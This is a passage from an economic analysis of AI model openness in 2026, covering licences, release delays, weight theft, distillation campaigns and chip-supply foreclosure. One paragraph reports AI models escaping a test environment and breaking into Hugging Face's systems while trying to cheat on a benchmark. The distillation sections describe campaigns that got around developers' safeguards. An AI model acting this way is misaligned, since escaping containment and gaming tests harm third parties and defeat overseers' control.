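Quality also runs from 0 to 1. For a model of median quality (0.169), raising the openness score by 0.1 increased adoption, relative to using none of these models, by almost half. The effect disappeared at a quality of 0.43 and was negative for the best model in the data (0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest this is because few people can run the largest models themselves, which makes permission to run them less valuable.

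Models with a larger following among developers also tended to have better successors. An extra 100 developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the successor's quality, which is large relative to the median of 0.169. This estimate comes from only 62 pairs of models and is barely statistically significant.

In the last step, Jamison and Yu compare the benefits of a little more openness with its cost:

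cost of openness = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

The short-term benefit of attracting more developers, for instance because some of them buy cloud services, covered less than half of the cost of giving weights away. The rest is attributed to the next generation of models. Having more developers now helps a company build a better next model, which brings in still more developers and revenue. The short-term benefit was clearly above zero only for Alibaba, which is consistent with its selling cloud services, and could have been zero for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral.

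These results depend heavily on the method, because Jamison and Yu had no data on what openness costs. They inferred the cost by assuming that companies choose the most profitable level of openness and that each extra developer is worth 2.5 units of profit. They then used that cost to estimate the value of a developer and got 0.03, about 80 times less than they had assumed. They tried repeating the two steps until the figures agreed, but the calculation was unstable.

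The "long-term benefit" is also whatever remains after subtracting the short-term benefit. If a company released a model to hurt a rival or please a government, the method would count that benefit as expected future revenue. Every model in the data already had public weights, so the study can help explain why some licences are more generous than others, but not directly why companies publish weights at all. The finding that openness falls among better models is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the inferred costs.

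### Licences and delays

Companies can also release weights and keep some of the income. Alderson describes a trend toward stricter licences, with DeepSeek as an exception. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The requirement costs the company offering the product almost nothing and gives Moonshot AI publicity rather than money.

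Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a greater commercial effect. According to Riley, anyone can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. The licence also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and forbids military uses.

The hosting rule applies to the companies that would otherwise compete the price down to cost. If Meta asked for 20% of a host's revenue, a host that pays $1.00 for chips would have to charge at least $1.25:

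lowest price = chip cost / (1 − Meta's share) = $1.00 / 0.8 = $1.25

Small hosts and companies that run the model for their own use would not have to pay the charge, which would limit how much Meta could ask for. Meta could also enforce a licence only against companies that a court can reach.

Delay is another way to keep some income. Alibaba has increasingly sold new models through its own service before releasing the weights, and it hasn't released some versions at all. If a model's income halves every h months, a developer that waits d months before releasing it collects this share of what it would have earned by staying closed:

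share kept = 1 − 2^(−d/h)

If a lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, as PitchBook estimates, a developer that waits six months before releasing a model's weights keeps 29% to 50% of the income, and one that waits a year keeps 50% to 75%. A developer can therefore earn much of a model's value and still get publicity and outside help from an open release, as long as people still want the older model.

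### Meta's two models

Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best models in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark with "no weights, no architecture paper, and no public methodology", according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Alderson took this as a sign that open weights were disappearing. Meta released the weights in October, when it already had a better product to sell.

| | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open |
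|---|---|---|
| Launched | 12 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Weights | Secret | Anyone can download them |
| Who sells it | Meta | Baseten, Fireworks, Together AI and others |

Two years after saying that it wasn't in the business of selling access to models, Meta was selling access to Muse Wonder. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Meta as the model's only supplier, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company also offers the model in Muse Code, its coding tool, and gives subscribers a stronger version.

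Meta built the open model from Muse Spark 1.2, which came out in August, and was already selling the newer version 1.3 for $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who want the latest Muse models still have to buy them from Meta.

Meta gave up little by releasing the older version, because customers could already download something better for much of the same work. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark, behind the Chinese open models Kimi K3 (85), GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, but it beat all three at choosing the right software tools for a task. It was far ahead of other American open models, scoring twice as high on the agent benchmark as Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines.

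Meta's Alexandr Wang said Meta kept Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Those may be real reasons, but a company that wanted only to protect its sales would have made the same choice.

### Who signed the July letter

On 24 July 2026, while the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter supporting open weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) argues that open models lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one supplier, and most of its signatories also had a commercial reason to sign.

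| Business | Some of the signatories | What they gain from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | More companies that need hardware |
| Clouds and business software | Microsoft, IBM, ServiceNow | Models to host or build into products |
| Open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to keep releasing them |
| Sharing models | Hugging Face | More models and visitors |
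| Applications | Perplexity, Replit | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they own shares in |

The letter's requests also suit its signatories. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and much of the money for this would go to Nvidia and cloud providers. They also ask the government not to restrict open models too early. They defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, though they accept that closed developers can have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying.

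These arguments have merit even when companies have a commercial interest in making them. Competition between hosts does lower prices, and a customer that has the weights can change suppliers. Signatures also didn't always follow commercial interest. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release a model, so what companies do with their best models is better evidence of what they want.

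### Safety reasons for staying closed

Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Amodei, argues that a developer can't withdraw or correct a model once others have the weights. He worries that criminals could use open models for cyber or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States. He also wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

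The July letter accepts part of this. It says open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves.

Both sides could cite an incident that month. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios. Commercial closed models then refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models on its own computers. The attack showed that keeping weights secret doesn't make a model safe. It also showed how much damage a capable model can do, and OpenAI could at least shut its models down. As Artzi points out, Hugging Face also had a company to hold responsible.

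Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, because people would be running it without the protections in Meta's own services. Meta says the model met the company's standards for release. But users who can retrain the model can also try to remove its safety training, so the extra training mainly protects against misuse by people who run the model without retraining it.

A company's safety motive for withholding weights is hard to tell from a commercial one, because the most capable model is usually both the most dangerous and the most profitable. Both motives also weaken once a rival has released an equally capable model, because publishing another then adds little danger and costs little revenue.

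Profit and safety motives would lead to different choices in unusual cases. A small model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else might earn little, so a company worried only about profit might release it, while one worried about safety would keep it secret. A model that leads the world at something harmless, such as reading long contracts, would be safe to release, but the company would lose revenue by giving it away. How a company handles such models would be better evidence of its motives than its public statements.

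### When to expect a release

The inequality at the start of this section implies that a company is more likely to release a model's weights if it earns money from complements and the model isn't the best available. The table compares this rule with companies' decisions to release or withhold some of their models.

| Model | Important complements? | At or near the overall lead? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
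| Nvidia's Nemotron | Yes, chips | No | Released |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 | Yes, cloud | No | Released |
| Google's Gemma | Yes, cloud and advertising | No | Released |
| Google's Gemini | Yes, cloud and advertising | Yes | Secret |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Few | No | Released |
| Anthropic's Claude | Few | Yes | Secret |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Few | Close, but behind | Released |

In these examples, whether a company releases a model depends more on the model's quality than on whether the company sells complements. Google has as much to gain from selling cloud services as almost anyone, yet it releases only its weaker models. OpenAI and Moonshot AI have few complements, and both have released models that weren't in the lead. Complements may matter more for how long a company can afford to keep releasing models, since a company without them needs another source of money to train its next model.

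These few examples helped suggest the rule, so they can't also prove it. Muse Spark fits the rule poorly because Meta kept version 1.2 closed from August to October, even though Meta earned plenty from advertising and Kimi K3 was already free and better at coding. Meta released the weights only when it had Muse Wonder to sell, which suggests that a company also keeps its own best model closed, even when better models exist.

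Muse Wonder should be a better test of the rule. If the rule is right, Meta will release the model's weights some months after an open model matches it, probably with limits on large hosts. If Meta still keeps the weights secret a year after that match, the rule understates the importance of either safety or Meta's new income from selling models. The rule also predicts that Moonshot AI or DeepSeek would stop releasing its best model if it took a clear overall lead. If the company released that model anyway, this would be strong evidence against the rule and would suggest that the company had motives other than profit.

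## Theft and imitation: what a leaked model is worth without chips

A developer that keeps its best model closed can still lose control of it. Someone may steal the weights, learn how the developer produced them, or train another model to behave the same way, but none of these gives them any chips.

| What leaks | What the taker gets | What the taker still lacks | Can the owner reverse the loss? |
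|---|---|---|---|
| The weights file | The complete model, including abilities the developer withholds from customers | Chips, serving software, later versions | Only by recovering every copy |
| Know-how | A way to build similar models and improve on them | Chips for training, data, experienced staff | No, though a court can punish its use |
| Behaviour, through distillation | A different model with some of the same skills | The rest of the original's ability, and chips to train and run the new model | No, but the owner can block further copying |

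Stolen weights are useful immediately but become outdated within months, whereas know-how also helps whoever obtains it improve their next model. Know-how usually spreads when people change jobs, which is mostly legal. But in March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

### Stolen weights up to December 2026

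The best-known leak of model weights did their owner little commercial harm. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies had already spread, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, so it lost no sales, and in July it released the next version to almost everyone.

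In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, studied how to secure more valuable weights. It listed 38 ways to attack them and defined five levels of protection. It judged that no company could yet reach the highest, which should withstand the most capable states. Large file sizes help defenders a little. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours, so limits on outgoing data can slow a thief and give staff time to notice.

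As of 5 December 2026, no leading developer was known to have publicly confirmed the theft of its closed flagship model's weights. In the nearest case, the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. The July 2026 "escapes" described in *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) were attacks by AI models on other companies' systems during tests, not thefts of weights.

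The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and an owner who does notice may keep quiet.

### What developers report about distillation

Distillation leaves more traces because the taker has to query the model repeatedly. In the simplest version, the taker sends a "teacher" model many tasks, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to write similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. The teacher's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, is especially useful because it shows the steps as well as the result. Developers of closed models therefore tend to hide or summarise it.

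Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image model into smaller open ones. The disputes concern copying without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

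Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, has much larger figures.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
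| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company to collect them.

These totals depend on which accounts Anthropic attributes to each company. In an earlier letter to US senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so at most 93 million of the later total came from July. At least 58 million therefore came from May and June, twice what the letter counted for April to June. Anthropic must have linked many more accounts to Alibaba after the letter.

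Not every exchange became training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, with Moonshot AI forwarding almost 300,000 in ten days. If this is right, companies short of chips were using Anthropic's to serve their customers.

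Other American developers report similar campaigns on a smaller scale. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in one campaign against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It blames people working for Moonshot AI for a "core cluster" of the activity, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this.

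### The accused companies' replies

The US government makes a stronger claim than the developers do. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

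Some details don't fit either. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so it could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

The agencies also say that Moonshot AI used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee, replied to an earlier version of this charge that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He joked that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two weeks is far too short for pre-training but may be long enough for some fine-tuning. The timing also doesn't rule out the use of older Claude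 models, which had been available for months.

China's Ministry of Commerce says the accusations lack evidence and a legal basis. It adds that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation with commentary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET points out that the ministry was denying the practice while calling it common in both countries. After the agencies' September advisory, the ministry again called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. Shen quotes several experts who say copyright doesn't protect a model's output.

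It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place. Three American developers describe it independently, and Anthropic says some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It is much less certain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

### How much ability distillation transfers

Experiments show large gains on easy tasks and small ones on hard tasks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about 3 billion weights on reasoning from three commercial models and compared it with a version trained only on questions and final answers.

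| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the competition problems, training on the reasoning as well as the answers raised the student's score by one to five percentage points over training on answers alone. Even the large gain in school mathematics probably came from teaching the student to use skills it already had, since Meta reported about 78% on GSM8K for its own fine-tuned version of a Llama model of this size.

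A small model doesn't always learn more from a stronger teacher model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models had trouble learning from the reasoning of much stronger ones. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says skills pass to smaller models "with minimal performance loss".

Chinese developers train student models with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, so results from very small models may understate how much they gain from distillation. Anthropic says its own research found a "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no scores. It also found that a distilled model lacked the teacher's safeguards and could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks, even when the copied exchanges contained little about them.

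Distillation is also cheap compared with a large training run. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 output tokens, the total would be 302 billion tokens. At the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, they would cost about $7.6 million, plus the cost of input tokens. Anthropic's February argument that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips holds for training the student model, but the teacher model's owner supplies the chips that generate its answers.

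### What a stolen copy can earn

A thief who has the weights must supply the chips. With the same hardware and software as the owner, each of the thief's chips produces as many tokens as each of the owner's:

thief's output = thief's chips × tokens per chip-hour

thief's output ÷ owner's output = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1%

A thief with 1,000 chips can therefore take at most about 0.1% of the sales of an owner with a million. The real share would probably be smaller, because the thief may have to write serving software for an unfamiliar model. In a shortage the owner might lose nothing, since other customers would be waiting for its capacity.

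The thief could have run a good open model on the same chips without stealing anything, so the theft is worth only the extra price that customers will pay for the better model. Suppose that premium is $4 per million tokens, and each chip produces a million tokens an hour with either model. A thief with 1,000 chips gains $4,000 an hour, or about $2.9 million a month. If the premium halves every six months, the stolen file is worth about $25 million over its life. The same file would be worth $25 billion to someone with a million chips and enough customers.

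Even the $25 million figure depends on the thief being able to sell openly. A host that advertised a stolen model would attract lawsuits, and few large companies would send it their data.

### Attacks and training need far fewer chips

One capable copy of a model is enough for a targeted cyberattack, so an attacker doesn't need the computing capacity to serve millions of people. In one case Anthropic describes, a criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

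Renting sixteen B200s, enough to run a very large model, for those 34 hours would cost about $3,800 at November's index price of $6.94 per chip per hour. At the speed Lambda measured for Kimi K3, they would produce about 36 million output tokens. Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the criminal used, but even 360 million would cost only about $38,000.

The attackers in Anthropic's report didn't need stolen weights, because they used Claude through ordinary, fraudulent or stolen accounts, which Anthropic could ban. A thief who runs a private copy of the weights has no account to ban, and can also try to remove the model's safety training.

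The danger a theft adds depends on how much better the stolen model is than those anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a theft would give an attacker roughly that much of a head start. The gap can be smaller for a particular model. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 rivals the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the general public.

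A stolen model is also an excellent source of training data for other models. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that 1,000 GB200 or GB300 chips could generate 302 billion tokens, the output assumed for Alibaba's whole campaign, in about 14 hours if inputs were short or 24 days if they were very long. The thief would need no account that the developer could ban, and could see the model's full reasoning. Training a large student model on this output would still take many chips, but the thief could instead fine-tune the stolen weights directly.

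### Rented chips, state clusters and published files

A thief could rent more than 1,000 chips. At $5 an hour each, the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering for early 2027 would cost $2.2 billion a year. They would give the thief 5% of the capacity of an owner with a million chips, or less if the owner's chips are newer. Renting on this scale would be hard to hide, and the thief would need billions of dollars in sales from a stolen product to pay for it. According to Parekh, new US rules also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres.

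Still, the protection that scarce chips give the owner depends partly on how much chips cost to rent. It weakened in November as rents fell, and would weaken further if chips became plentiful.

States can own large clusters and don't need to make a profit. A government with 100,000 suitable chips could run a stolen model at a tenth of the owner's scale, for its armed forces, intelligence services or domestic companies. Few of those users would have been the owner's customers. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell in China, so it would lose little current revenue there, though it might lose a future market. The theft could greatly harm other countries' security, almost immediately.

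Publication is a much bigger threat to sales, because every host could then run the file on its own chips. In the earlier pricing example, the closed developer charged up to $5.50 per million tokens at a chip rent of $3, a markup of up to $2.50. If the file were public, competing hosts could sell the same output for $3, and the developer would make nothing from buyers willing to use those hosts.

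Many buyers wouldn't switch to a stolen copy. Large clouds in the United States and Europe would probably refuse to host one, and companies that need contracts and support would stay with the owner. If buyers who make up a third of sales left, the developer would lose a third of its markup. Hosts would also need chips, which in a shortage they would have to take from other models. Prices may adjust slowly even when hosting is legal, since most hosts of Kimi K3 still hadn't undercut Moonshot AI's output price after four months.

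A leak can endanger security within days, but it can cause a large loss of market share only if someone publishes the weights and willing hosts have spare chips to run them.

### Why a stolen file doesn't get cheaper 13-fold a year

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year. Ever smaller models can reach that level, but a stolen model keeps the same number of weights, so it gets cheaper to run only through better chips, lower chip rents and better serving software. If those cut its running cost threefold a year, a rate assumed here for illustration, the cost of a job priced at $10 today would change as follows.

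| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model with the same ability | $10 | $0.77 | $0.06 |
| The stolen file | $10 | $3.33 | $1.11 |

After two years, the stolen model would cost almost 19 times as much to run as a newer one of equal ability. In the short run, its cost can also rise. B200 rent rose 31% between June and late November 2026, which would have made an unchanged model 31% more expensive to run on the same chips with the same software.

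A thief with a skilled team could get more of the 13-fold decline by compressing the stolen model or distilling it into a smaller one, but would then bear the costs of developing models.

Dangerous abilities get cheaper at roughly the faster rate, whether or not anyone steals a model. A stolen model is useful to an attacker mainly in the months before free models match it.

### Effects on investment and on keeping models internal

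Developers have less reason to pay for training if others can take the results. Take the earlier example of a $2 billion model whose income halves every six months, and add a monthly chance that a leak will wipe out all remaining income. The income it needs in its first month is

training cost × (ln 2 / 6 + monthly chance of a leak)

| Monthly chance of such a leak | Income needed in the first month |
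|---|---|
| 0% | $231 million |
| 2% | $271 million |
| 5% | $331 million |
| 10% | $431 million |

This is close to the worst case. A private theft that took 0.1% of sales would barely change the first figure. Distillation may matter more to investors because it goes on all the time. If it made a model's income halve every six months instead of every twelve, the income needed in the first month would double from $116 million to $231 million.

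Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Fortune that the accusations against Alibaba could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that doubts about future profits would probably matter more to investors. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes disagreed and argued that American companies don't yet trust the cheaper Chinese models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

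So far Anthropic's accounts support Rolfes. Its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, soon after the largest distillation campaigns. Without distillation, revenue might have grown faster, but fear of copying hasn't stopped Anthropic from committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

Developers have a stronger incentive to keep models internal, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected users. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research can keep the benefits while rivals train on the outputs of older models. But it gives up revenue, which for a leading model may be hundreds of millions of dollars a month. The weights can also still be stolen, though the developer can store them in fewer places.

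Most developers try something in between. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning, checks the identity of suspicious users and blocks requests that look like extraction. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would harm customers who were wrongly suspected.

Such defences can shift the copying to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, where its staff thought the safeguards were weaker. Withholding a model therefore protects its developer's lead only while no competitor sells one about as good.

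## Who can cut off access to chips, clouds and models

Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but suppliers of computing power can still cut off their customers. A cloud company can stop renting out chips when a contract ends, and a government can forbid the rental sooner. How much control a supplier keeps depends on whether the customer owns its hardware or pays for computing power as a service.

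| What the customer has | What the supplier can still withhold | When the customer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Later versions | Over months, as the model becomes outdated |
| Chips it owns | Repairs, software updates, newer chips | Over years |
| Rented chips | Everything | When the contract ends, or at once if a law requires it |
| Access to a closed model | Everything | Within minutes |

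A chip smuggled into China is almost as hard to recall as a published model. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) uses this point to defend letting Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips outside China. Under that arrangement, American companies earn the profits, and the US government can monitor the work and end it almost instantly. Four days after the article appeared, the government announced limits on such rentals. Cutting off a customer also gives up the leverage that the threat provided, because the customer then has every reason to find a substitute.

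### When it pays to turn a rival away

A company is vertically integrated if it operates at two stages of production, such as renting out chips and selling a model. SpaceX, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also trains Grok, which competes with Claude. Google sells Anthropic computing power while developing Gemini. Such a supplier could deny or degrade a rival's access to an input it needs, which is called foreclosure. It might give the rival fewer chips in a shortage, offer it older ones, or charge it more. The rival would then have to raise its prices or turn customers away, and some of its customers would move to the supplier's model.

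The supplier gives up rent when it does this, so foreclosure pays only if

share of lost customers who move to the supplier's model × markup per chip-hour > rent from the rival − rent from the next tenant

Suppose the rival pays $5 per chip-hour and another tenant would pay $4.50. The supplier's own model earns a markup of $4 on the tokens a chip produces in an hour. Turning the rival away costs the supplier $0.50 per chip-hour, so it is profitable if more than one in eight of the customers the rival loses switch to the supplier's model. If the next tenant would pay only $3, more than half would have to switch. Foreclosure costs the supplier least in a shortage, when other tenants are waiting and the rival will have the most trouble finding chips elsewhere.

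SpaceX's position in late 2026 didn't favour cutting off Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, and when it gave up 50,000 H200s, SpaceX had to offer them below the market rate. People who left Claude might also choose OpenAI or Google over Grok. So far SpaceX seems more concerned with keeping its chips rented than with weakening a competitor, although its incentives would change if Grok became a closer substitute for Claude.

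### Slower service and missing features

Closed developers can also foreclose rivals, because many applications depend on their models. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, offers Claude to its users and competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* argues that foreclosure in such markets is unlikely to show up in list prices. The essay describes three other methods:

- giving rivals slower or less reliable service, for example by putting their requests further back in the queue
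- withholding features, such as long inputs, new versions or the ability to use outside tools
- programming an AI agent to send users to the developer's own services when it chooses a tool for them

A developer may not want to drive its customers out of business, because it earns money from them and they make its model more useful. The essay cites earlier research on competing ecosystems in which the owner does best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving".

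Outsiders can test whether a developer gives rivals slower service without seeing the weights or anyone's private data. They would send similar requests through the developer's product and a rival's account, with the same region, load and service level, and compare the slowest responses. The essay suggests investigating a gap of more than 15% that lasts for a week without a documented reason. If the slowest 5% of requests take at least 2.0 seconds in the developer's product and 2.4 seconds in the rival's, the gap is 20%. But the developer's product may run in the same building as the model and share its memory of earlier requests. If that accounts for 0.3 seconds of the difference, the remaining gap is 5%.

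The essay's remedy, "Neutral Inference", would require equal service for similar customers, records of how agents choose tools, and non-discriminatory terms. It would apply only to developers that many products depend on and can't easily replace. This is a sensible way to look for foreclosure, but the essay doesn't measure any actual cases, and a developer that knew the 15% threshold could stay just below it.

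Open refusals to supply are easier to document than hidden ones. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding start-up, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders usually find it hard to tell what motivated a refusal.

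An open model gives an application company some protection, since the developer cannot withdraw it. The company still needs chips, but it can choose among many hosts.

### Nvidia's money and three possible futures

Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, which could give it a reason to favour them when chips are scarce. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, describe a circular arrangement between Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave. Nvidia had announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and CoreWeave had contracts worth $22.4 billion to supply OpenAI. CoreWeave had in turn bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia owned about 7% of it. By their count, Nvidia's investments and commitments came to about $110 billion, or 67% of its annual revenue. By comparison, the telecoms supplier Lucent had committed 24% of its annual revenue to financing its customers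 before the crash of 2001.

That comparison makes Nvidia look more exposed than it was. The $100 billion was a multi-year plan, and without it the figure drops to about 6%. Kshirsagar and Chen point out that nobody had alleged fraud, unlike in several telecoms cases, and that the investments may be genuine strategic bets. Still, The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* reports "intensifying questions" about Nvidia's funding of customers such as neoclouds.

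Kshirsagar and Chen worry mainly about customers. Companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years in their accounts, but Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that a chip is useful for only one to three. Spread over six years, a $30,000 chip appears to cost $5,000 a year, but if it lasts three years at most, it costs at least $10,000 a year. The accounting makes low prices look affordable while Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google sign up business customers. The outcome when the full cost comes due depends on technology and on how easily customers can leave.

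| Do models keep improving with more compute? | Can customers switch easily? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Less important | Those with the most training capacity stay ahead |
| No | No | Early suppliers keep their customers despite better offers |
| No | Yes | Newcomers compete, and much of the early spending was wasted |

Kshirsagar and Chen thought the middle row most likely and compared it with Google's lasting dominance of search. They dismissed the top row because models seemed to have reached a plateau. In 2026, however, METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, so that premise no longer holds. Kshirsagar and Chen also argued that a crash wouldn't help newcomers because the failed companies' chips would be obsolete. Such short chip lifetimes look doubtful, since rents for the H100 rose four years after its launch, and at the rents of late 2026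 newcomers would have wanted those companies' chips.

Their point about switching doesn't depend on a plateau, since customers who have built a model into their systems will tolerate a somewhat worse or more expensive product before switching. But half of the developers in SlashData's survey already used both open and closed models, which means many customers have an alternative.

### The efficiency defence and what regulators have found

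Integration can lower prices as well as raise them. Take the earlier market in which the price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units on sale, and each unit costs $3 to supply. A monopolist that owns both the chips and the model would charge $7.50. If one monopolist sells the chips and another sells the model, each adds its own markup:

chip price = (12 + 3) / 2 = $7.50

final price = (12 + 7.50) / 2 = $9.75

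Buyers therefore pay 23% less when a single company owns both stages. This saving disappears if either stage is already competitive. Integration also lets a developer design its model and chips together, and lets a cloud company borrow more cheaply because it has a guaranteed customer.

Competition authorities have found many ways that companies could shut out rivals, but much less proof that they have done so. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds, and the investors got some rights to information and consultation. The staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and make switching harder, but didn't conclude that anyone had broken the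 law. Two months later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI, so merger rules didn't apply.

In December 2025, while investigating Meta, Italy's competition authority issued a temporary order requiring the company to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The case is about access to users rather than chips.

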